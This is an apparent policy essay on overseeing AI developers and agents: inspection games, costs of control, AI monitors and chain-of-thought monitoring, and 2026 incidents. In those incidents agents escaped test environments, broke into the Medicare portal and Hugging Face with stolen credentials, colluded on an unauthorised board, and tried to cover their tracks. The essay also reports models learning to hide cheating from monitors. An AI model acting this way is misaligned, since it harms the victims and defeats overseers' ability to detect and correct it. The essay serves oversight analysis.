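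On this account, the ministry has little trust in the printing firm because it expects little from the firm. Loi and colleagues also describe a person whom others leave alone because he is unreliable. He is so unresponsive to correction that supervising him would waste money.

The treasurer is harder for them to explain. They count only monitoring that the truster carries out at her own cost, so an audit that the law requires of every charity would not reduce the director's trust in him. But if she ordered the audit herself to reassure the donors, their theory implies that she trusts him less than she would have without it, and it is hard to see why.

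Reduced monitoring seems better treated as a common effect of trust than as trust itself. A regulator may rarely inspect a company because it has good reason to trust the company, or because it has too few inspectors. In the second case, it depends just as heavily on the company's good behaviour but has no grounds for expecting it.

### How often an inspector has to look

An official who doesn't trust a developer can ask how much monitoring would give it a reason to comply anyway. Game theorists study this question with inspection games. Suppose a developer gains *g* by breaking a rule, for instance by skipping an expensive safety test. An inspector visits with probability *q*. If the developer has broken the rule, the inspection detects the breach with probability *d*, and the developer then pays a penalty *F*. Its expected penalty is *q* × *d* × *F*, so complying is at least as profitable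 as breaking the rule when this is no smaller than *g*, or equivalently when

*q* ≥ *g* / (*dF*)

A developer has a financial reason to comply when the expected penalty for a breach is at least as large as the gain from it. The expected penalty is the penalty multiplied by the chance of an inspection and the chance that an inspection detects the breach.

Suppose the gain from a breach is 1% of the developer's annual turnover and the penalty is 3%, the same percentage as the EU's highest fine for providers of general-purpose models. If an inspection detects half of all breaches, the inspector has to visit two times in three to deter one. If it detects only 30%, the required rate is 111%, so even inspecting every time would not be enough.

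This assumes the developer keeps its gain after being caught. If it has to give up the gain and pay the fine, each detected breach costs it 4% of turnover, and the inspector can visit less often.

| Share of breaches an inspection detects | Inspection rate needed if the developer keeps its gain | Inspection rate needed if it gives up its gain |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 33% | 25% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% |
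| 30% | No rate is high enough | 83% |

A regulator can make up for poor detection by inspecting more often, but only until it is inspecting all the time. For breaches that are hard to recognise, such as leaving the worst results out of a safety report, it may do better to spend money on expertise and access than on more visits. The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for the large companies it covers, so in this example a single fine would not outweigh a gain of 1% even if the state detected every breach. The state would also have to rely on other consequences, such as bad publicity.

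Trust enters the calculation through *g*. A developer whose managers care about safety, or whose customers would leave after a scandal, gains less from breaking the rule. If it gains nothing, nobody needs to inspect it. An official who trusts a developer is in effect betting that *g* is that low, but a developer with a lot to gain would also want her to believe that.

### Why a larger fine may not reduce breaches

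So far the inspection rate has been fixed, but in practice an inspector often chooses how frequently to visit, and visits cost money. If the developer always complied, the inspector would find nothing and stop coming. The developer could then break the rule safely, which would give the inspector a reason to return. If either side settles into a predictable routine, the other has a reason to change its behaviour.

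In the game's "mixed equilibrium", each side acts unpredictably, with probabilities that leave the other side indifferent between its two options. The developer is indifferent when the inspection rate equals *g*/(*dF*). For the inspector, let *k* be the cost of a visit, *B* the value to the inspector of catching a breach, and *b* the probability that the developer breaks the rule. A visit is worth *b* × *d* × *B* on average, so the inspector is indifferent when

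*b* = *k* / (*dB*)

If an inspection costs $200,000 and detects half of breaches, and catching a breach is worth $4 million, the developer breaks the rule 10% of the time.

Neither the fine nor the developer's gain affects this breach rate. If the legislature doubles the fine from 3% of turnover to 6%, the developer complies at first. The inspector then finds fewer breaches and cuts back on visits until breaking the rule pays again. The inspection rate falls from two in three to one in three, and the breach rate stays at 10%. But if the cost of a visit halves, the breach rate falls to 5%.

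The breach rate also depends on how much the inspector values catching a breach. A breach may embarrass a regulator that has publicly approved the model, and a regulator that wants a friendly relationship with the developer may prefer to avoid a confrontation. If catching a breach is worth only $1 million to the inspector, the breach rate rises to 40%.

The breach rate is easier to understand as the share of breaches across many companies or occasions, because no company decides whether to break the law by drawing lots. The result also assumes that the inspector is free to cut back on inspections. If a law fixes the inspection rate slightly above the threshold, the developer has a reason to comply every time, and a larger fine lets the legislature set a lower rate. This supports fixed inspection schedules and permanent inspectors like those at American nuclear plants. But the legislature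 has to keep paying for visits that find nothing, and an agency that hasn't caught anyone for five years may struggle to defend its budget.

### The hidden costs of control

The inspection game assumes that monitoring doesn't change the developer's motives, but an economics experiment suggests that monitoring may make people less willing to cooperate.

Falk and Kosfeld (2006), in *The Hidden Costs of Control*, paired people as principals and agents. The agent started with 120 points and could give some to the principal, who received two points for every point the agent gave up. The principal could leave the agent free to choose or impose a minimum, which was 5, 10 or 20 points in different versions of the experiment. Agents stated what they would give in either case before they learned the principal's decision. A purely selfish agent would give nothing when free and exactly the minimum otherwise,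 so a principal paired with one would always earn more by imposing the minimum.

| Minimum the principal could impose | Average given when the agent was free | Average given under the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 points | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 points | 17.4 | 25.4 |

Most agents gave less when the principal controlled them by setting a minimum. The principal therefore lost more than they gained from a low minimum, while the highest minimum more than made up for the lost good will. Most of the agents who reacted badly said they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

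Later work found a smaller effect. In *Hidden costs of control*, Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2011) repeated the two weaker versions four times with 476 people and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but these were usually too small to significantly undermine its benefits. When they asked people how motivated they would feel in imaginary workplaces, however, the answers resembled those in the original study. They then ran the game with 228 people who received a flat fee, and the hidden costs clearly outweighed the benefits. People seem to resent control more when their choices don't affect their pay, so officials should be careful about using a company's complaints to predict what it will do.

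How people react to control also depends on its source. De Chiara's *Control Aversion in Hierarchies* reports a laboratory experiment in which people reacted more strongly to control by a direct superior than by a more distant one. *Hidden Costs of Control Under Aligned Monetary Incentives* describes a different game, with an investor as a third player, in which control did less damage when it followed impersonal rules. If these results carry over to AI governance, a law that requires every large developer to accept inspectors should cause less resentment than an official who singles out one company.

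The experimental results may not carry over well to companies, because the experiments involved individuals playing for small sums and a corporation doesn't take offence as a student does. Its employees might, however, and a regulator needs their help with matters that no inspection schedule covers. Embedded evaluators depend on engineers mentioning problems that nobody thought to ask about, and incident reporting depends partly on staff admitting that something has gone wrong. An inspector who treats every conversation as an interrogation may get little beyond the documents that the law requires.

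### The criticism of audit culture

In her 2002 Reith Lectures, O'Neill argued that British schools, hospitals and universities had to meet performance indicators chosen because they were easy to measure. Professionals then worked towards the indicators instead of serving pupils and patients well, and the public became more suspicious. Michael Power, a professor of accounting, had argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors increasingly examined an organisation's internal controls rather than its work. Organisations reshaped themselves to be easy to audit, and the resulting certificates gave reassurance but little information. When an audit failed to catch a scandal, the usual response was to demand more audits.

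Power's criticism applies closely to some proposals for AI. A developer that wrote a lax safety framework and followed it exactly would pass the annual audit that OpenAI proposed in June 2026. O'Neill's point about indicators applies to the ministry, too. If the vendor's bonus depends on how quickly the agent closes cases, the agent may close difficult ones too soon, and the monthly figures will still look good.

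The case for checks is also strong. In two pollution cases, more trust in the companies would have meant dirtier air. In the Gujarat experiment, factories polluted less when auditors had no reason to please them. Volkswagen's cars passed laboratory emissions tests for years, and researchers uncovered the fraud by measuring exhaust on the road.

O'Neill wants what she calls "intelligent accountability", in which independent people who understand the work judge how well an institution is doing it and leave the institution room to govern itself. In a later comment on O'Neill, quoted by Loi and colleagues, Baier takes trust to involve "leaving the trusted to get on with their work", so she sees more auditing as a sign of less trust. Baier is right that an audit can express distrust, but the example of the charity's treasurer shows that it need not.

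The criticism is most persuasive when a check measures something other than what people care about. If the benefits official required clerks to tick a box confirming that they had reviewed each refusal, the vendor could soon report that they had ticked every box. The official would learn more by choosing 60 refusals at random each month and having an experienced caseworker decide them again without seeing the agent's answer. If one refusal in 20 is wrong, the sample has a 95% chance of including at least one wrong refusal. This is still an audit, but it examines the decisions themselves, and the easiest way for the vendor to do well is to make the agent decide correctly.

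### Who monitors the monitor?

The caseworker who decides those 60 cases might be careless or reluctant to contradict the machine. Her manager could check her work, but then someone would have to check the manager. Some trust is therefore always needed, and monitoring shifts it to the person or system that does the monitoring. This helps only if they are more trustworthy than the party they watch.

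Developers face this regress when they use AI systems to watch other AI systems. A busy agent takes far more actions than people can review, so another model reads its activity and raises an alert when something looks wrong. Suppose the ministry's agent takes 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are improper. A monitor flags nine of the 10 and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, which produces about 1,000 false alerts. If staff have time to read 100 alerts chosen at random, they will find roughly one improper action a day. The monitor examines every action and flags 90% of the improper ones, but the ministry detects only about 9%. In the inspection game, *q* is therefore 1 and *d* is 0.09, so the penalty would have to be at least 11 times the vendor's gain to deter it. Sorting the alerts by seriousness would help a great deal if the monitor sorted them well.

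Choosing a monitor involves a compromise. A copy of the agent's own model understands the work well, but it may share the agent's blind spots, and if the model has a hidden aim, the copy probably has it too. An older, weaker model is less likely to be capable of elaborate deception, but also less likely to follow what the agent is doing. Either monitor may be vulnerable to the same attack as the agent, since a sentence in a claimant's letter that redirects the agent could also instruct the monitor to ignore the result.

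Adding monitors helps only if they make different mistakes. Two monitors that each miss one breach in 10 would together miss one in 100 if their errors were independent. Two copies of one model might miss exactly the same breaches, in which case the second copy would add to the cost without catching any more of them.

The regress can end, because the ministry can test a monitor without trusting it. Its engineers could plant 100 improper file requests among the agent's real activity and count how many the monitor reports. This would give them an estimate of *d*, which is required for the inspection game and which inspectors seldom know. The estimate would cover only the kinds of misconduct the engineers had thought of, and the vendor must not learn which cases they planted. Outsiders can also test a developer's monitors, as METR and Redwood Research did at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, though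 the public still had to take OpenAI's word for the repairs it made afterwards.

### Reading a model's chain of thought

Monitors are more useful if they can read a model's reasoning as well as see its actions. For instance, a plan to use someone else's password may appear in a model's chain of thought before the model tries the password, which lets the monitor stop it. Reasoning also helps the monitor distinguish a mistake from a deliberate breach, which a log of opened files may not do.

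The regress takes a different form when the monitor reads a model's reasoning, because the evidence comes from the system under suspicion. The reasoning may leave out what actually determined the answer. Researchers at Anthropic found in 2025 that models that had used a hint to answer a question often failed to mention it in their reasoning.

Training can make this worse. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2025 that when they penalised a model for reasoning openly about cheating, it learned to cheat without revealing its intention. The problem resembles O'Neill's complaint about performance indicators. A chain of thought is informative while nobody rewards the model for making it look good, and a developer that trains a model until the alerts stop may only have taught it to hide the behaviour that triggered them. Officials should therefore ask whether a developer used its monitor's output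 in training before they treat a low number of alerts as reassuring.

In 2026 developers still relied heavily on monitoring models' chains of thought to catch misbehaviour, and they did catch some this way. But the method seemed to be getting less reliable, as both OpenAI and the UK AI Security Institute acknowledged.

An inspection regime that used to work can fail if detection declines. With the earlier figures of a 1% gain and a 3% penalty, a regulator that inspected two times in three would give developers a reason to comply if its inspections detected half of breaches. If a new model's reasoning were harder to read and detection fell to 30%, the same fines and number of inspections would no longer be enough, and the inspection records might not show the change.

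If the agent's chain of thought includes a plan to open another claimant's file, the benefits official has good evidence of a fault, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the agent left the file alone. To check whether it did, she should rely on the ministry's own database log, which records every file the agent opened, whatever reasons it wrote down.

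## How officials learn what deployed systems do

Unless somebody reads the ministry's log, the official learns of a fault only when a claimant complains. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984), the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz named these two ways of supervising an organisation. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators examine a sample of an agency's work on their own initiative. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups spot trouble and complain, and they step in when they receive a complaint.

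McCubbins and Schwartz argued that the US Congress sensibly prefers "fire alarms", where it responds to complaints, to "police patrols", where it inspects a sample of agencies' conduct. On patrol, legislators spend most of their time on conduct that nobody objects to and can still miss violations outside the sample. Complaints direct their attention to violations that voters care about, and the people who complain do much of the oversight work.

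The benefits official could use both, by having a caseworker decide 60 refusals again each month (a patrol) and by hearing claimants' appeals (a fire alarm). But a fire alarm works only if someone notices the harm, connects it with an AI system, and reaches an official who will act. Nobody will appeal when the agent wrongly approves a claim, and a claimant whose file the agent opened by mistake will probably never find out.

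Officials could use a register of public AI use to decide which systems to monitor, but it would not include systems that a company is still training or testing. Those systems can also affect outsiders if the company connects them to the internet. In four incidents that came to light in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google got into other organisations' systems during training or testing.

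### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 OpenAI was training an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards on its public products. According to a company statement quoted in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), one of the model's tasks was to research government spending per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria, Australia.

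Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It found that the portal's public interface would pass instructions to the server without a password, and used this weakness to read internal files and create a small test file.

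OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The agency's staff found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the national cybersecurity coordinator and the country's AI Safety Institute heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced it on 24 September.

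The government received notice 83 days after the breach (84 counting from 18 June, the date in America). OpenAI took 54 days to record the breach and another 29 to tell the government.

The first notice was also unreliable. OpenAI wrote in its email that its review had found no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or keys. In its statement of 28 September, the company listed credentials among the things the model retrieved. OpenAI may have learned more in between, but an official who relied on the email might have left stolen credentials in use.

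The government's first account also needed correcting. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said OpenAI's contacts with three other government websites appeared "entirely normal". OpenAI later said its agents had found an exposed access key at Victoria's health department and used it to query a reporting system. It said it was unclear how much of that information should have been accessible.

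The Medicare breach itself seems to have done little harm. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached patients' records, and Albanese called the effect on personal privacy minor.

Services Australia might have noticed the breach without OpenAI's help, because the agent ran commands on the agency's server and left a file that no employee had created. According to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026), Albanese promised that investigators would examine why government systems had missed the breach. The government accepted the resulting review's 18 recommendations on 10 November, but Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes that the government did not release the findings. Marles said the review had found the country's cyber defences strong, according to Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator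 after OpenAI agent breach* (2026). Without the findings, the public cannot judge how that fits with a breach that Services Australia missed for 83 days. Services Australia was also one of the bodies that carried out the review.

OpenAI also had to answer to parliament, where its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a hearing on 6 October. No criminal investigation had begun, because nobody had formally reported a crime, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

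### Hugging Face and the other incidents

OpenAI found the Medicare breach while looking for other victims after the attack on Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers store and share AI models and code. Between 11 and 13 July, agents in one of OpenAI's hacking evaluations escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the agents used stolen credentials to get information they needed for a task.

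Hugging Face, the victim, disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company did not conclude until 20 July that its agents had probably been responsible.

OpenAI published a report on 26 August, as did METR and Redwood Research, who had softened parts of theirs after OpenAI commented on a draft. METR found that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to work out how the evaluation scored them, not to steal the answers. Axios reported in September that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the breach.

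| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | Notice to authorities | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal (OpenAI) | 19 June, Australian time | OpenAI, by 12 August | 10 September | 24 September, by the Australian government |
| Hugging Face (OpenAI) | 11–13 July | Hugging Face, by 16 July | Unclear | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its part later that month |
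| Three organisations (Anthropic) | From April | Apparently Anthropic, by 30 July | Unclear | 30 July, by Anthropic |
| Three companies (Google) | May | Unclear | Unclear | By early October |

Anthropic's breaches happened because the company had set up some of its evaluations incorrectly. Anadolu Agency reported that Mythos 5 had also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python software, and that 15 systems had run it. A government team that routinely scanned the library for malicious packages might have found this one, but it might not have known that an AI model had written it.

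In Google's case, The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* reports that Gemini guessed login details. Repeated guesses usually leave a record of failed logins, so the affected companies may have had evidence before anyone told them. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії* calls the May incident the first known case of a model breaking out of a controlled test into real systems, but some of Anthropic's incidents seem to have happened earlier.

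No government is known to have noticed any of these incidents first. Hugging Face detected the attack because it was monitoring its own servers, and that detection led developers to search their old records. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA a decir* (2026) reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian parliament that his company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation logs and found no similar cases on Australian sites. If the agents had failed to get into Hugging Face, OpenAI might never have looked for what happened in June. The number of known incidents is therefore a poor guide to how many have occurred.

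### Logs and identifiers for agents

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Alan Chan and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for detecting such behaviour, recommends activity logs, real-time monitoring, and identifiers that show when an AI agent is taking part in an interaction. Companies that deploy agents could provide all three. When people run agents on their own equipment, providers of computing power and online services could supply some of the same information.

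The software around a model makes an activity log by writing an entry each time the agent acts. The entry might give the time, the model version, the tool the agent used, the website or file it reached, and the response. The operator stores the entries where the agent cannot alter them. This is a practical concern, since KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents tried to cover their tracks over the summer.

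The operator also has to decide how long to keep a log. If OpenAI had deleted its records after 30 days, it would have had none from 19 June to find in August. The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically and deployers to keep the logs for at least six months. That would have been long enough in the Medicare case, but these logs usually stay with the company until an official asks for them.

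An identifier lets the other party to an interaction check who operates an AI agent. In one method, the operator creates a pair of cryptographic keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. The agent uses the secret key to sign each request to a website. The website checks the signature against the published key, and can then allow, limit or refuse the request. If something goes wrong, the website's staff know which operator to contact.

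Companies have built parts of this system since 2024. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, supports signed requests from automated visitors under the Web Bot Auth scheme. OpenAI adopted signatures for its ChatGPT agent in 2025, and Visa announced a protocol that helps shops recognise customers' shopping agents. These identifiers mostly identify the company behind an agent. Chan and colleagues also wanted identifiers for individual agents, which would help an investigator separate one faulty agent from thousands of harmless ones.

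The Australian incidents show why an internet address may not be enough to identify who is responsible for an agent. OpenAI's agents retrieved some data through other companies' browsing and download services, so a website could have seen one of those companies' addresses instead of OpenAI's. A signature that passed through those services would have identified OpenAI. But signatures are useful only if agents attach them, and websites cannot safely assume that every unsigned request comes from a human. A signature also shows only who is responsible for an agent, not whether the agent will behave well.

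The benefits ministry could require both measures in its contract. The ministry would keep its own database log, and other departments' systems would accept requests from the agent only with a valid signature. This would help the ministry trace a request to the agent that made it, even if the agent should not have made the request.

### Reports from model and cloud providers

A company that runs a model for customers can see what many of them ask it to do. It could verify who its customers are and watch for suspicious patterns, such as an agent trying thousands of passwords. If a pattern triggered an alert, the company's staff would review the activity, suspend the account if necessary, and notify the victim and the authorities. Some developers already publish reports of misuse they have stopped. In November 2025, for example, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude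 to do most of the work in a hacking campaign.

Cloud companies see less of what a model does, but they know which customers rent large numbers of chips and for how long, which can help them tell who is building one. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers' identities and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such reports could alert officials to a developer they had not heard of, but would not show what its models did afterwards.

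Reports from model providers would be most useful when a customer misuses a model. They would have added little in the Medicare case, because OpenAI was both the provider and the operator. A cloud company might have noticed unusual traffic leaving OpenAI's training systems, but a model that reads thousands of websites for research would produce unusual traffic even when behaving properly.

### Duties to report incidents

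Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI* notes that companies in Australia could decide whether to disclose a breach by their agents. OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament that they would welcome a legal duty to do so. Other governments had already set deadlines for reporting some kinds of incident. The table gives the date by which OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach if each rule had covered it, counting from 12 August.

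| Rule | Deadline for a first report | Latest date for the Medicare breach |
|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 72 hours | 15 August |
| EU Code of Practice, for serious cybersecurity breaches | 5 days | 17 August |
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 27 August |
| No legal duty (Australia in 2026) | None | OpenAI wrote on 10 September |

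The strictest of these deadlines would have given the government notice 26 days earlier, but still 57 days after the breach. The clock normally starts when the developer learns of an incident, so a reporting deadline cannot shorten the time it takes to discover one, and can even give a careless company a reason not to look. Legislators could avoid this by requiring developers to monitor any model that can reach the internet, or by starting the clock when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident.

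OpenAI says its current monitoring would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff immediately, and that it now blocks live internet access in the training environments involved. Kwon told parliament that the new monitoring had let the company warn the New South Wales government about another improper access within 48 hours. That would be much faster than 83 days, but it is a single case reported by OpenAI itself.

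The definition of an incident may matter more than the deadline. Under SB 53, a reportable incident generally involves death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe, so the law would probably not have covered the Medicare breach. Even if it had, the report would have gone to California, not Australia. The Australian review asked the government to consider a broader duty that would include "misaligned behaviour or agentic cyber incidents". It also suggested ways to encourage reports of near misses, which would help officials learn about weaknesses before they cause harm. But if the definition is too broad, staff may have to search for one serious breach among thousands of reports of failed attempts by agents to gain access.

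Australia has not yet settled these details. Albanese promised a new regulator that could impose significant penalties, under a law the government plans to introduce in 2027. Bot Mutiny lists six obligations under consideration, including rapid notice of incidents, independent evaluation of models and published safety frameworks. The review also asked officials to consider making it an offence for a company not to take reasonable steps to prevent its model from causing harm. The AI researcher Toby Walsh supports criminal liability for the people in charge because he thinks AI companies are almost too rich to fine.

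The threat of prosecution could also discourage prompt reporting. A manager who might go to prison is likely to call a lawyer before calling the government, and the lawyer may advise her to say as little as possible. The review therefore suggested protecting disclosures, modelled on Australian rules that limit how cyber agencies may use what companies tell them about an attack. The protection should be narrow, so that a company can't escape punishment for recklessness just by reporting the incident. For instance, the government could promise not to use a timely report as evidence, but remain free to prosecute on evidence it finds elsewhere.

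Governments also have to be ready to receive reports. Services Australia had a round-the-clock security centre, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox that staff checked once a day. OpenAI should have used a better channel for something this serious. Even so, the agency and other officials took nine days to tell the prime minister's office, and a stricter deadline for OpenAI would not have shortened that delay. A single government contact for AI incidents, staffed at all hours, would cost little compared with a new regulator.

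### Privacy, cost and concentration of power

Records that help officials find an agent's faults can also expose private information about the people it serves. A full transcript of the benefits agent's work would contain claimants' medical letters and bank details, and a thief could more easily steal one archive of transcripts than thousands of separate files. The ministry could reduce this risk by recording which files the agent opened without copying their contents, and by letting investigators see a transcript only when they have a stated reason. Deleting transcripts early would protect claimants further, but would make it harder to investigate breaches discovered months later.

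Basic logs cost little to store. If an AI agent takes 100,000 actions a day and each entry needs two kilobytes, six months of entries would fit on a memory stick. Reviewing them is far more expensive, even when AI monitors pick out the suspicious ones. Small companies may also struggle to afford staff who can investigate alerts and meet a 72-hour deadline, so it would be sensible to apply the heaviest duties only to developers of the most capable models.

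Chan and colleagues warned that measures to make agents' activity more visible could also concentrate power. Model and cloud providers that monitor agents would learn about their customers' businesses, including competitors' businesses, and could cut off customers they disliked. If websites accepted only agents with approved identifiers, whoever approved the identifiers could shut out new companies or people who run their own agents. A government with access to all the logs could use them to watch its critics. Open technical standards and a choice of bodies that issue identifiers would reduce the first two dangers, and requiring officials to get a court order before reading transcripts would reduce the third.

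These risks are easiest to justify when an agent can do serious damage. The ministry has good reason to log every claimant's file the agent opens, but a government would need a much stronger reason to demand a central record of everything people ask their personal assistants to do.

### Whistleblowers and the dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may know about problems that leave no trace outside the company, such as a manager ignoring a warning. They can report these problems before anyone is harmed, but they may lose their jobs for it.

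California's SB 53 protects safety staff who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with authority over them or the authority to deal with the problem. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports. The EU AI Office opened an online channel for anonymous reports in November 2025.

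These protections do not clearly cover an employee who talks to an outside evaluator. That gap mattered when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the start of October 2026. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Balesni had also worked on the case.

*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report in the Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account of both sides. On 1 September a news site published details of how OpenAI had designed its Astra model. OpenAI investigated the leak, and its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators suspected Ryan Greenblatt, who had helped METR with its investigation, of the leak and wanted to see the researchers' conversations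 with him. Some of the researchers had set their Signal messages to disappear. The company dismissed all three about a week later.

OpenAI said the three people it dismissed had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, and denied punishing them for raising safety concerns. It said it had not approved Signal for such conversations, though this was not its only reason for the dismissals. In a public statement quoted by the Associated Press, it added that its work required "a high degree of trust".

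All three deny sharing confidential information outside the company and say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Greenblatt also denies leaking confidential information to the news site. The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites ‘significant breach of trust’* (2026) quotes Korbak as saying the company told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, although "talking to METR was my job". He believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Balesni said the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations.

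Wang said OpenAI had told her she was losing her job for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She replied that she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI said it had no problem with the access itself.

The public evidence does not show which account is right. A company can legitimately investigate a leak of its designs, and disappearing messages make it harder to clear anyone of suspicion, though they are also a common precaution in the technology industry. OpenAI could have supported its account without publishing secrets by giving each researcher a written list of the rules it said they broke and letting an independent person check the list against the evidence.

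Whatever OpenAI's motive, the dismissals may discourage other employees from speaking. Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were afraid to talk to outside evaluators or raise safety concerns. His account is second-hand and he is in dispute with the company, but it is plausible, because employees who do not know which conversation led to a colleague's dismissal cannot tell which ones are safe. The researchers urged OpenAI to keep working with outside groups, and KJZZ reports that the company said it agreed with their recommendations.

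Korbak wants companies to write clear rules for how staff may deal with auditors. Such rules could name the approved channels, list the few subjects that employees must not discuss, and protect staff who make honest mistakes. Legislators could also extend whistleblower protection to conversations with accredited assessors who have agreed to keep trade secrets. Without that change, an engineer in California has clearer legal protection when she reports a concern to the attorney general than when she raises it with an on-site evaluator, who may understand the problem better.

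## Whether officials can interpret what they are shown

An attorney general who receives an engineer's warning about a training run may be unable to tell whether it describes a disaster or a routine fault. The benefits official could have the same trouble with her ministry's log. Suppose it shows that the agent opened 4,000 files in one day while handling 3,100 claims. The extra files might be a serious breach, or they might be normal because a couple's claim requires two files. To find out, she needs someone who understands both the log and the benefit rules and has time to check.

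### The argument from capability asymmetry

Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that oversight rests on the assumption that overseers can independently evaluate what they oversee, and that this assumption weakens as AI systems become more capable than their supervisors. He calls this difference in ability "capability asymmetry".

He argues that a wider gap changes the kind of obscurity officials face. COMPAS, the American sentencing tool, is a fairly simple statistical model that its maker keeps secret, so a law forcing disclosure would let any trained reviewer assess it. Disclosure helps much less when a model detects that it is being tested and changes its behaviour. It also helps little when a company writes its own safety standards, runs the tests and interprets the results, because nobody outside the company checks that work.

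Rost rates six existing arrangements against six requirements drawn from political theory, such as whether anyone can hold the overseer to account and whether anyone can halt the system. One of the six arrangements, international nuclear inspection, serves only as an analogy. Inspectors can count centrifuges without being as clever as the people who built them, and he thinks AI capabilities offer nothing comparable to count. For each of the other five, he rates the following number of requirements as strained or failing:

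| Arrangement, from the smallest capability gap to the largest | Requirements strained or failing, out of six |
|---|---|
| Sentencing tools in American courts | 3 |
| US regulation of medical devices that use AI | 1 |
| EU AI Act | 3 |
| UK AI Security Institute | 4 |
| Frontier developers' voluntary commitments | 6 |

The pattern is weak evidence for his claim. The medical regulator does best although the devices it regulates are more sophisticated than sentencing tools, and Rost attributes this to its legal powers and long experience. He acknowledges that ordering the cases by institutional maturity would fit about as well as ordering them by the capability gap. He also made every rating himself. The UK institute's worst rating is for its inability to correct or halt a system, and Parliament could give it that power without anyone understanding models better.

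Rost expects legitimacy and people's ability to contest decisions to suffer first as the gap widens. He says it would count against his view if they failed first where the gap was small. In sentencing, which has the smallest gap of his cases, both are already strained, though they have not failed. This suggests that secrecy and weak rights of appeal can do similar damage without a sophisticated system.

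His best evidence is that models recognise tests, but a model doesn't need to be more capable than its evaluators to do this, since Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests with a few lines of code.

He also doubts that officials can use the usual tests for choosing which expert to believe, such as past accuracy, agreement among experts and freedom from conflicts of interest, because a frontier model has no community of peers to compare it with. But officials are usually deciding whether to believe a human assessor, such as one at METR. They can still ask whether METR's earlier findings held up, who disagrees with them, and what METR stands to lose.

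### What the technical institutes have to work with

Governments have set up technical institutes partly so that ministers do not have to read model evaluations themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute says it has £66 million a year in funding, more than 100 technical staff and priority access to publicly funded computing. Its parent department, DSIT (2026), reports that the institute has tested over 30 advanced models, or roughly one a month since it opened in November 2023.

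| Body | Staff and money | Pay for specialists | Models and developers covered | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Over 100 technical staff, £66 million a year | Up to £145,000 in a 2025 advertisement | Over 30 models tested, by agreement with the main developers | Cannot compel access or stop a release |
| CAISI (United States) | Up to $10 million from Congress in 2024, for its predecessor | Most federal salaries capped at $195,200 in 2025 | Models that developers submit voluntarily, and some that are publicly available | Cannot compel access or stop a release |
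| EU AI Office | Over 125 staff in 2025, not all of them technical | EU pay scales | Every provider of a general-purpose model on the EU market | Can demand documents and test models, with fines from the Commission |

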